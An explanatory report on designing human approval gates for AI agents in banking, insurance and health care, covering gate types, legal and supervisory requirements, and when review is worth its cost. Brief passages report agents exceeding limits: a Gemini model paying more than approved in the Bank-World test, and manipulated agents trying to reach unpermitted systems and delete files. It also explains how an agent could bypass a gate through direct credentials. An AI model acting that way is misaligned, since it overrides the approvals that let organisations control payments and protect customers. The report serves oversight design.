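# Human approval gates for AI agents in regulated work: before payments, before release, on uncertainty and after the fact

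## What an approval gate is and the four kinds

An approval gate is a point in an AI agent's workflow where a person's review decides whether the agent may act or continue acting. A bank may let an agent prepare a transfer that an employee then releases. A hospital may let an agent draft a discharge letter but require a doctor to read it before it goes to the patient. Organisations in regulated work use these gates because they are accountable for what their systems do, and because some actions, such as paying, sending or deleting, are hard or impossible to undo.

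### Agents, tool calls and an example

The word "agent" has no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features: an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Such a model produces text, which cannot make a payment by itself. According to Zhu and Cai (2026) in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a model becomes an agent when surrounding software lets its output change something outside the model.

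That software gives the model a set of tools, which are other programs. A tool call is a request by the agent that one of them do something, such as look up a record or make a payment. In what Zhu and Cai describe as a typed call, the request names an operation and its arguments, such as "pay" with an account number and an amount. The receiving service can then check who is asking and whether the request is well formed, and keep a record. The survey *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, April 2026) describes the resulting cycle. The model receives a view of the current state, retrieves what it needs, plans, makes a call, observes the result and revises its plan. It repeats this until the job is done or it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

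An invented insurer will serve as the example from here on. It handles 1,000 claims a day, and a human review of one claim takes six minutes and costs €6. Its agent deals with a claim in five steps:

1. It reads the claim file.
2. It checks whether the policy covers the loss.
3. It sets an amount.
4. It pays.
5. It writes to the claimant.

A mistake in one step of such a chain carries into the steps after it. If the agent overlooks an exclusion in step 2, it may carry out the next three steps perfectly and still pay a claim that the insurer did not owe, and the payment itself will look normal.

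### The boundary between analysis and action

The first three steps change only the insurer's own working papers. An employee who spots a wrong amount at that stage can correct it and lose only time. Step 4 moves money, and step 5 gives a customer a statement that the insurer may have to stand by. The boundary between analysis and action therefore runs between steps 3 and 4, where the workflow starts to change things outside itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, also starts its advice on human review with the decision that turns proposed work into an external effect, such as publishing something, modifying data or contacting a customer.

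IMDA makes a similar distinction between tools that only read from a system and tools that write to it. This is easier to enforce because permissions already work that way, but the two distinctions don't always match. An agent that adds a note to a claim file is writing, even though the note affects no one outside the organisation. Searching an outside service for a claimant's name and diagnosis technically counts as reading, but it sends that information outside the organisation.

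Gates cluster at the boundary because a reviewer who approves work earlier may be approving something the agent then changes, while a reviewer who sees it later can only repair mistakes. IMDA's list of actions that should need approval mostly describes crossings of this kind: permanent deletion, sending communications, making payments, and final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law. The list also includes atypical behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. This could happen at any step, so a designer can't choose one step in advance for the gate.

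### The banking rule behind it

Long before AI agents existed, banks separated preparing a payment from releasing it, an arrangement usually called maker-checker. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), written for Citi's business customers, describes one person, the maker, who creates a payment request and a second person, the checker, who verifies and releases it. The customer decides which types and sizes of transaction need a checker and names a pool of checkers, preferably at least three, so that payroll isn't delayed when one is on holiday.

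Supervisors expect the same separation inside banks. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, announced thirteen principles, including segregation of duties, in *The Basle Committee Issues a Framework for Internal Control Systems* (1998). It still lists the *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) as current. National rules can be more specific. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires banks' controls to cover the "four-eyes" principle, under which it lists cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures.

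An agent with a decision gate in front of it is a maker with a checker, and much of the reasoning behind maker-checker controls still applies. Kayhan says a second person guards against scams that fool the first person, stolen passwords, processing errors and dishonest staff. A forged invoice can fool an agent as well as a clerk. A checker protects against stolen passwords only if the maker cannot release the payment alone, and the same is true when the maker is software. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on human approval in agent workflows, points out that an agent that merges code can bypass the gate by calling the service directly if it holds the credential for the final step.

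Two safeguards carry over less well to agents. A human maker can type only so many requests a day, which also limits how many the checker has to review, and an agent removes that limit. A checker can also ask a human colleague why they did something. An agent will answer the same question, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

### What a gate consists of

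Every approval gate has a trigger, evidence, a reviewer, a set of possible answers, a time limit and a record. Designers tend to think hardest about the trigger, but several known failures occur in the other parts.

The trigger is the condition that halts the workflow. It can be a type of action (every payment), a threshold (payments above a certain sum), a warning signal or a date. For the simplest case, *Guarded Commits* uses the notation ACT for the step that makes the irreversible call and HUMAN for a blocking step before it.

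Guidance differs on how much evidence an approval request should include. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear, with the risk and perhaps a confidence score but no long logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a request identify who owns the decision, what is at stake, the supporting evidence, the options, a recommended action, why automation cannot decide, what is on hold, and what will allow it to resume. Both recommendations are reasonable, so a designer has to fit all this information into a short, clear request. IMDA reports one attempt by Tencent, whose coding assistant CodeBuddy puts a plain-language explanation beside a complicated command. For a database backup, the explanation describes the copy and adds that the original will not change. This should help, but the same system writes the explanation and proposes the command, so a reviewer who reads only the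 explanation is checking the agent's account of the command rather than the command itself.

The reviewer needs the authority to refuse and enough knowledge to tell when to do so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that teams name the person or role that owns the decision, because otherwise no one is accountable for it.

Most approval gates need to offer the reviewer only four options: approve, edit, reject, or pass the request on to someone with more authority or expertise. IMDA thinks approve or reject is enough for simple matters such as database access, prefers editing when the reviewer is looking at a plan, and suggests a written justification for high-risk actions. Many coding agents also offer "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that this option silently widens what the agent may do, because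 each click removes a future approval request and nothing restores it.

Approvals also differ in scope. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on simulated banking tasks, an approval covers only one particular action and amount, and submitting a request gives no permission to proceed. Agents do not reliably respect these limits. In one task, a Gemini model had approval to transfer only $43,650. It saw that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway.

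The time limit determines what happens when nobody answers. IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default if reviewers can't be reached. This is clearly the safer default for a payment, but at the insurer it means that a claimant with a flooded kitchen has to wait. A time limit therefore works best when the request can go to a second reviewer, as it can in Kayhan's pool of three.

Finally, a gate needs a record of who saw what and what they answered, and the software has to act on that record. *Guarded Commits* describes production set-ups in which approval happens in an outside system, so the program carrying out the final step has nothing to check. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), a gate must ensure that approved work happens and rejected work does not. In a test of 300 paired approvals, seven remained unfinished. More worryingly, four publicly available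 workflows built with the automation tool n8n went ahead with the protected action after the reviewer had chosen Reject. Four workflows are too few to show how common the fault is, but they do show that a working Reject button doesn't guarantee that the software will block the action.

### Four kinds of gate

Gates in regulated work differ mainly in what sets them off and in how much is still preventable when they do.

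| Kind | What triggers it | Does it block? | Harm it can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision gate | A payment, trade, credit decision or other financial action | Yes, until a reviewer approves | The wrong payment or decision itself | Reviewer time and delay on every case, sound ones included |
| Quality gate | A document or message about to leave the organisation | Yes, until a reviewer releases it | A false statement or a disclosure reaching someone outside | Careful reading by someone who knows the subject |
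| Escalation gate | A signal of uncertainty or of an unusual case, from the agent or a check on it | Only the cases that raise the signal | Errors in those cases | Wrong cases that raise no signal go through |
| Audit gate | A date, or a number of completed actions | No single action, though it can stop the agent from continuing | Repetition of an error; past errors only where someone can reverse them | Errors take effect before anyone looks |

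At the insurer, a decision gate would sit between steps 3 and 4, and a quality gate just before step 5. A reviewer who notices a wrong amount in the letter at the quality gate is too late to stop the payment, which went out in step 4. If the insurer wants that reviewer to protect the payment as well, it has to hold the payment until the reviewer approves the letter.

An escalation gate could open anywhere, for instance in step 2 when the agent finds two policy clauses that contradict each other. Its attraction is that it saves attention, and attention is what the first two kinds consume. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for human approval while the agent is running. They describe how a single programming task can set off dozens of requests, until the user becomes an "OK-button machine". That is approval fatigue, the decline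 in attention when a person must approve many requests of which nearly all are sound. (The systems they name, such as Claude Code and Cursor, are largely tools for programmers. The popularity of run-time approval there shows that developers find it workable. It doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, in software or in insurance.)

Unlike the other three gates, an audit gate doesn't stop individual actions. If the insurer's agent develops a fault the day after an audit, it will keep settling 1,000 claims a day with that fault until the next one. An audit is a gate only if the auditors' findings determine whether the agent may continue as before.

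### Other ways to divide the ground

These four names are a working classification, which no law or standard appears to fix. "Decision" and "quality" refer to what the agent is about to do, while "escalation" and "audit" refer to when a person gets involved, so the categories can overlap. For example, a payment that stops only when the agent is unsure passes through an escalation gate, even though money is at stake. A letter that promises a claimant a certain sum is a message and arguably a financial decision too. In such cases, finding a reviewer who could recognise the error matters more than choosing the label. The names are still useful because payments and correspondence usually have different reviewers, who need different evidence.

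Zhou and colleagues divide gates by timing alone and find three common patterns: approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation when the system detects a risk signal. Decision and quality gates both fall under the first. The second pattern is wider than an audit gate, which comes after the effect. It also includes cases where a person inspects the agent's finished work before the system commits it, which can still prevent the harm.

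Another common scheme sorts actions by severity. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to use three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a variant in which software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a permitted list, and sends the rest to a person. Unlike the four kinds, severity tiers mainly help to decide whether an action needs a gate. They give little guidance on who should review it or what that person should look at.

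Gates can also be classified by stage of work. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of agents that handle requests for software changes, describes a system in which reviewers can step in at intake, at planning and at the result. A reviewer would find an error like the overlooked exclusion more easily at step 2 than in a finished payment order. Digital Applied's *Agentic Approval Gate Framework* (2026) also has four types, but its four are advisory, validating, blocking and escalating.

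Newcomers are most likely to meet terms that describe where the human stands. *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, from the marketing technology newsletter chiefmartec, defines them unusually clearly. With a human *in* the loop, the agent pauses and waits for a decision, while with a human *on* the loop, it keeps running as someone watches and can intervene. The newsletter adds a human at the edge, who receives the exceptions, and a human after the loop, who examines outcomes. These correspond roughly to escalation and audit gates. Its human before the loop sets objectives and rules, which is necessary but involves no gate.

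People often use "human in the loop" for all of these, and the imprecision matters most for the first two. IMDA's scale of human involvement runs from a person who approves every action to one who only observes an agent that needs no approval, and a vendor could describe either end as human oversight. A quick way to tell the first two apart is to ask whether a payment still goes out if the reviewer does nothing. It does with a human on the loop, but a human in the loop has to approve it first.

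## What laws and supervisors require of human review

Laws rarely require human review of every action. Most legal texts on AI require only that a person be able to intervene, or that people can ask for human review after a machine has made a decision about them. The clearest exception is American health insurance, where several states allow only a clinician to refuse care. Financial supervisors recommend approval gates more often than legislators require them, but mostly in guidance that creates no new duties.

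A designer needs to know what can happen to an organisation that ignores a statute, a supervisor's guidance or a voluntary framework. Breaking a statute can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Ignoring guidance is usually not an offence in itself, but the supervisor may use the guidance to judge whether a firm has met duties that do bind it. There is no penalty for ignoring a voluntary framework.

### The EU AI Act

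The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy, assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, or decide who is eligible for public benefits. AI in medical devices can also qualify. Home insurance claims are not on the list, so the rules would not cover the insurer's agent when it pays for a flooded kitchen, though they would cover an agent the same company used to price life insurance.

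The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many compliance plans written before the change will still show the old date.

Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

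- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A bank that builds its own credit agent has the duties of both provider and deployer. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

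Neither article requires a person to approve every decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for police and border work. A bank could comply by putting a decision gate on every loan application. It could also use an escalation gate and a working stop button, as long as the person in charge could really notice a bad decision and reverse it. The second arrangement becomes harder to defend as the agent handles more applications per hour.

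### Automated decisions in EU and UK data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, applies more directly to the insurer's agent. Since May 2018, Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a large claim probably meets that test because it denies someone money they may be owed under a contract, while paying a claim in full is unlikely to meet it.

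The article allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive categories. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording that would let firms use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

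The insurer can therefore comply in two ways. It can put a decision gate before every significant refusal, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. Or, if an exception applies, it can let the agent refuse claims, with a human review for anyone who asks. The second option resembles an escalation gate, except that the claimant triggers the review and the refusal has already taken effect. It costs much less but protects only claimants who ask for a review.

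In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU made the first option harder to satisfy. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, neither company would owe her the protection of Article 22, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the lender would lack the information to explain the score.

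The ruling concerned two separate companies, and the court did not say how strong the reliance must be. The ruling does not settle what happens when an agent recommends a refusal and a clerk at the same insurer confirms it, but its reasoning applies fairly well to that situation. If clerks almost always follow the agent's recommendation, a claimant could argue that the agent made the decision and the clerk only passed it on.

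The UK has relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Such decisions are still banned, with narrow exceptions, if they use health data or other sensitive categories of data. A British home insurer could therefore let its agent refuse claims without a gate, if it gives customers a proper route to a human reviewer. An insurer handling injury claims probably needs a decision gate, because those files contain medical records.

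The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of the person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

### Denials of care in American health insurance

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, comes closest to requiring an approval gate. Health insurers may use AI when they review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether the treatment is necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

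An insurer can meet this requirement with a decision gate that lets the agent approve a request by itself but sends anything less than approval to a clinician. The design also has to account for the word "delay", because an agent that keeps sending requests back for more documents could break the law without ever refusing one.

Other states have drawn the line in different places:

- Arizona has required since July 2026 that a medical director personally review each denial on grounds of medical necessity, using independent judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
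- Texas has barred automated systems since September 2025 from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly".
- Nebraska has prohibited since January 2026 only the use of an algorithm as the *sole* basis for a denial.

An insurer whose agent drafts a denial for a doctor to sign faces much less legal risk in Nebraska than in Texas. An insurer that operates in all of these states would do best to design its process to meet the strictest state's law. State insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' health costs directly.

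### What financial supervisors expect

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has published the most detailed international guidance on approval gates in finance, the June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB has no power to bind anyone, and the draft describes its contents as a menu and adds that following them does not excuse a firm from local law. But a briefing by the law firm Skadden, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), predicts that the practices will influence how supervisors behave, which seems likely because the same supervisors sit on the FSB.

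In the draft, the FSB suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. For payments, it suggested requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and keeping agents out of payment systems so that a person has to carry out the transaction. These are all decision gates. It also listed looser arrangements, such as an escalation gate, where a human steps in only when the agent's confidence is low.

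The FSB gave a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that might suit case-by-case approval. Approving every claim at the invented insurer would take 100 hours of review and cost €6,000 a day. The draft also acknowledged that close monitoring of agents has limits. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB observed that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. At one bank in the FSB's case studies, an agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and the fraud team approves each new rule before it goes live. This avoids part of the problem because the team reviews a rule only once, however many transactions it later screens.

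The FSB's final report came out on 15 October 2026 with 12 voluntary practices, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists in full. The FSB strengthened its draft advice on agents, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and the FSB calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. A firm that had followed the draft with a general policy that important actions need approval would, to follow the final version, have to write down which actions need it, and above what amount or under which conditions.

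The FSB also dropped its June suggestion of adapting human resources controls to agents and treating them as "synthetic employees". Its final report instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

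A bank may let a clerk release larger payments after a year of good work because the clerk's judgment will probably be much the same next month, but an agent with an equally good record may behave differently after an update. A firm that relaxes a gate because of an agent's record should therefore tighten it again when the model, tools or instructions change. An FSB case study reported by DIGIT gives a reason for caution. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

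**United Kingdom.** The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its good-practice paper, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. The paper creates no new requirements, but its 20 case studies illustrate how firms might meet existing duties. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their areas. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features the FCA found in firms using AI responsibly. The FCA also found firms that had deployed tools first and added governance later. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, staff at those firms had no clear route for escalating a problem or challenging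 a decision when risks emerged.

A British firm should therefore treat escalation gates with written triggers as expected, even though no rule prescribes them. But according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA warns firms against relying too heavily on a person to catch a model's mistakes, and suggests that they consider changing the model or how they use it. Banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority, whose statement on model risk, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls it a live expectation "with enforcement bite".

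**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting on its Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025 and proposed a 12-month transition period. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers compliance when it assesses a firm's risk. Under the proposal, firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, then match their controls to the rating. An agent that pays claims on its own would rate higher on reliance than one that prepares them for a clerk to approve, so MAS would expect a firm that removed the approval gate to strengthen its other controls.

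IMDA's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is voluntary and covers every sector. It lists actions that should need approval, and recommends that organisations train approvers to recognise the common ways agents fail and that they regularly audit whether human oversight still works.

FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has no rule specifically for AI agents. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and FINRA told firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, listed agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk and suggested that firms consider where to place a human in the loop. Firms can therefore choose where to put the approval gate, but they must be able to defend that choice. However, Rule 2210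 requires a qualified principal to approve many retail communications before use.

Banks have even less guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, but the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks still have a general duty to keep sound internal controls. Lending law requires a bank to tell an applicant the specific reasons for a refusal, but it does not require a human to make the decision.

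The table sets out where each text leaves a designer.

| Text | Force | Date | Gate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products | Decision or escalation gate, with power to reverse and stop |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | 25 May 2018 | Decision gate on significant decisions, or review on request where an exception applies |
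| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Binding | 5 February 2026 | Review on request; usually a decision gate where sensitive data is involved |
| California SB 1120 | Binding on state-regulated health insurers | 1 January 2025 | Decision gate on every denial, delay or change, with a clinician as reviewer |
| FSB final report | Voluntary | 15 October 2026 | Decision gates with risk-based triggers |
| FCA good-practice paper | Guidance on existing duties | 19 October 2026 | Escalation gates with defined triggers |
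| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectation | Consultation from November 2025; 12-month transition proposed | Whatever suits the risk rating |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | January 2026 | Decision gates at checkpoints, plus an audit of reviewers |
| FINRA Rule 3110 and 2026 report | Binding duty to supervise; advice on agents | Rule in force; report December 2025 | The firm's choice, if it can defend it |
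| US bank guidance on model risk | Non-binding; excludes agents | April 2026 | None specified |

### When a review counts as meaningful

Several of these laws depend on whether the reviewer looked at the case and could have refused approval, but a signature shows only that someone approved the decision. European data protection authorities state in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any influence on it does not count as human involvement.

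In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the closures. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as automated decisions.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off denials in batches after software flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If a Californian insurer did the same today, a licensed physician would nominally be making each determination, but could not review a patient's history in 1.2 seconds.

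The FSB draft defines oversight as meaningful when people have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The statutes mostly leave out incentive. A claims reviewer may have full power to reject the agent's proposal and still rarely do so if the manager counts only how many files they close. The FSB therefore suggests performance measures that reward the quality of review. It also recommends that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything unchanged and those who override the agent so often that the agent must be faulty.

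In practice, a firm that wants to defend its gate needs evidence of four things:

- **Power:** the reviewer can refuse or change the outcome without needing permission from someone who wants it to go through.
- **Knowledge:** the reviewer understands the subject and the agent's usual mistakes.
- **Information:** the reviewer sees the underlying file as well as the agent's summary of it.
- **Time:** the workload allows the reviewer to read what is in front of them.

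The last of these is the easiest to check from outside. The invented insurer allows six minutes per claim, so a reviewer could handle 80 in an eight-hour day. If the log shows one person approving 400 in a day, each claim got an average of 72 seconds at most, and the insurer would struggle to call that review meaningful. A high approval rate is weaker evidence, because it may mean either that nobody is reading the claims or that the agent is usually right. Telling the two apart requires testing reviewers on claims with known errors.

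In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, described in The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. After the SCHUFA ruling, whether the rules on automated decisions apply to these firms depends on how much their staff add to what the agent proposes.

### Principles or testable requirements

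Respondents to the FSB's draft disagreed about whether supervisors should demand such evidence. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, argued for principles that each firm applies in proportion to its risks, and against letting the practices become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). There is a good case for this. A rule that a human must approve every payment above a fixed sum would treat a routine transfer between a bank's own accounts like a payment to a stranger. It would also become outdated quickly as agents change. And a fixed rule can encourage the box-ticking that supervisors complain about, since a firm can satisfy it by hiring people to approve payments without checking them. JPMorgan Chase made a similar but narrower request, that how closely firms must trace an agent's actions should depend on the risk.

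Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the same consultation that the practices were clear but not enforceable or specific enough. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, complained that the FSB described controls without explaining how a board or supervisor could verify that they had worked. It asked for an up-to-date record of evidence for each practice and for new validation after defined changes. The company may well profit from such a requirement, but the Uber case supports its point by showing that a firm can have a review procedure and be unable to prove that the review influenced anything.

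GFMA objects to rules about how a firm designs its controls, while the critics mainly want proof that the controls work. A supervisor could require that proof without prescribing the design. Andrew J. Devin, who responded as an individual, proposed roughly this. Firms would need proof for each decision wherever they materially rely on AI, but could choose their own technical design. Low-risk uses such as administrative support would not carry the same burden.

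That seems the better approach, although it sets no clear threshold for "material". Devin's list of material decisions includes claims handling. Read literally, it would require the invented insurer to keep such proof for all 1,000 claims a day, including undisputed claims paid in full. A threshold based on harm, covering decisions such as refusals and unusually large payments, would take far less effort and still include the cases to which Article 22 is most likely to apply.

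## Deciding which steps need a gate

Where a law fixes the place of a gate, as California's does for denials of care, the organisation has no choice to make. Everywhere else it has to decide for itself which of the agent's actions a person should approve. The work goes best in this order:

1. List every action the agent can take.
2. Score each action for severity, for reversibility, and for whether a person could realistically judge it.
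3. Assign a gate, leave the action ungated, or keep it away from the agent.
4. Check that the staff can carry the load, and return to step 3 if they can't.

### Listing the actions

The list should come from the agent's permissions, because the process chart covers only what the agent is supposed to do. The insurer's chart has five steps, but the agent's account on the payment system may also let it change a claimant's bank details, cancel a payment or reopen a closed claim. IMDA calls the set of possible actions the agent's action-space. Nobody can write a complete list for agents that operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would, so the designer has to restrict which sites and accounts those agents can reach before listing anything.

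Some actions are dangerous only in combination. Changing a bank account is routine, and so is paying a claim, but an agent that does one after the other can send money to a thief. IMDA suggests taint tracing, or following untrusted data through the system to see what it can influence. At the insurer, the untrusted data includes every invoice and email a claimant sends.

### Scoring severity, reversibility and reviewability

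Dayos, a Singapore company that sells workplace automation, scored its own IT support tickets before it let an agent handle them. In the case study it contributed to IMDA's framework, it describes asking three questions about each type of ticket: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review the work at each step. The answers produced three tiers:

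- **60% of tickets**, such as password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a cross-section "biweekly", which probably means once a fortnight.
- **30%**, such as failed connections between systems. The agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, and a qualified engineer has to approve it before anything runs.
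- **10%**, such as security changes and releases of new software. The agent does not touch these.

Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. This shows that a company can run on such a scheme, but Dayos gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether the tiers are in the right place.

Password resets seem too risky for the lowest tier. IT staff can reset a password again, but they can't undo an impostor's access to private information in the meantime, and asking the requester to confirm doesn't help if the requester is the impostor. Reversibility scores should therefore reflect whether the harm can be undone, not just whether the setting can be changed back. IMDA makes a related point about changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale, which are hard to reverse even if the database entry is easy to edit.

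A three-point scale is usually enough to rate how hard an action is to undo. The organisation's own staff can reverse the easiest actions, such as entering a wrong amount in the working papers. Others need someone else's cooperation, as when an insurer asks a claimant to return an overpayment. Nobody can undo the hardest, such as sending a letter that discloses a diagnosis to the wrong person. Timing can move an action along the scale. If the insurer sends payments in one batch at the end of the day, its staff can still cancel a wrong one at noon.

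A severe, irreversible action has more need of a control, but a human gate is the wrong control if no reviewer could tell a good case from a bad one. Adding the scores for severity, irreversibility and reviewability together hides this problem, so reviewability should be considered separately. When reviewers can't judge an action, the designer can give them better evidence, break the action into parts that someone can judge, or withhold the action from the agent.

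For the insurer, the scores might look like this:

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Can a reviewer judge it? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim file | Low | Nothing to undo | Little to judge | No gate |
| Ask the claimant for documents | Low | Staff can withdraw the request | Yes | Audit gate |
| Pay a small claim | Low | Needs the claimant's cooperation | Yes | Audit gate |
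| Pay a large claim | High | Needs the claimant's cooperation | Yes, with the policy and file at hand | Decision gate |
| Refuse a claim | High for the claimant | Staff can reopen it, but the kitchen may stay wet for weeks | Yes, with the policy and file at hand | Decision gate, then a quality gate on the letter |
| Change bank details | High | None once a thief has the money | Only by contacting the claimant | Keep away from the agent |

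The drug company MSD instead grades whole agents on five levels of agency and gives those at the lower levels a lighter approval process. That saves time in a company with many agents. But a single grade per agent is too coarse for placing gates, because the insurer's agent both reads files and pays claims.

### When a review is worth its cost

Scores settle the extremes. In between are many actions, such as paying a mid-sized claim, where a reviewer could help but may cost more than the errors would. A short calculation can settle most of these. It needs four quantities:

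- *p*, the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong
- *d*, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong cases put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects
- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody can recover afterwards
- *c*, the cost of one review, including delay.

Without a review, the organisation expects to lose p × L on each case. With one, it loses only on the errors that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − d) × L, but it also pays c. The review is worthwhile if the first amount is larger than the second plus c, which simplifies to:

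**p × d × L > c**

At the insurer, p is 2%, d is 0.6 and c is €6. Multiplying p by d gives 1.2%, so about one review in 83 stops an error. Those 83 reviews cost about €500, so review pays only where an error would lose more than that. If tired or hurried reviewers catch only a fifth of errors, d falls to 0.2, the insurer needs 250 reviews to stop one error, and the threshold rises to €1,500. A gate on claims with €1,000 at stake would then lose money instead of saving it. An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting known errors. If it has never done so, it doesn't know whether its gate saves money.

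L is the loss from an error, which is easy to confuse with the size of the claim. If the agent overpays a €5,000 claim by €300, L is at most €300. If it wrongly pays €2,000 and the insurer recovers three quarters, L is €500. A wrongful refusal saves the insurer money unless the claimant complains, so a firm that counts only its own losses will conclude that refusals hardly need review. It should count the claimant's loss too. Where data protection law calls for human involvement in a refusal, the firm can't use this calculation to justify removing the gate.

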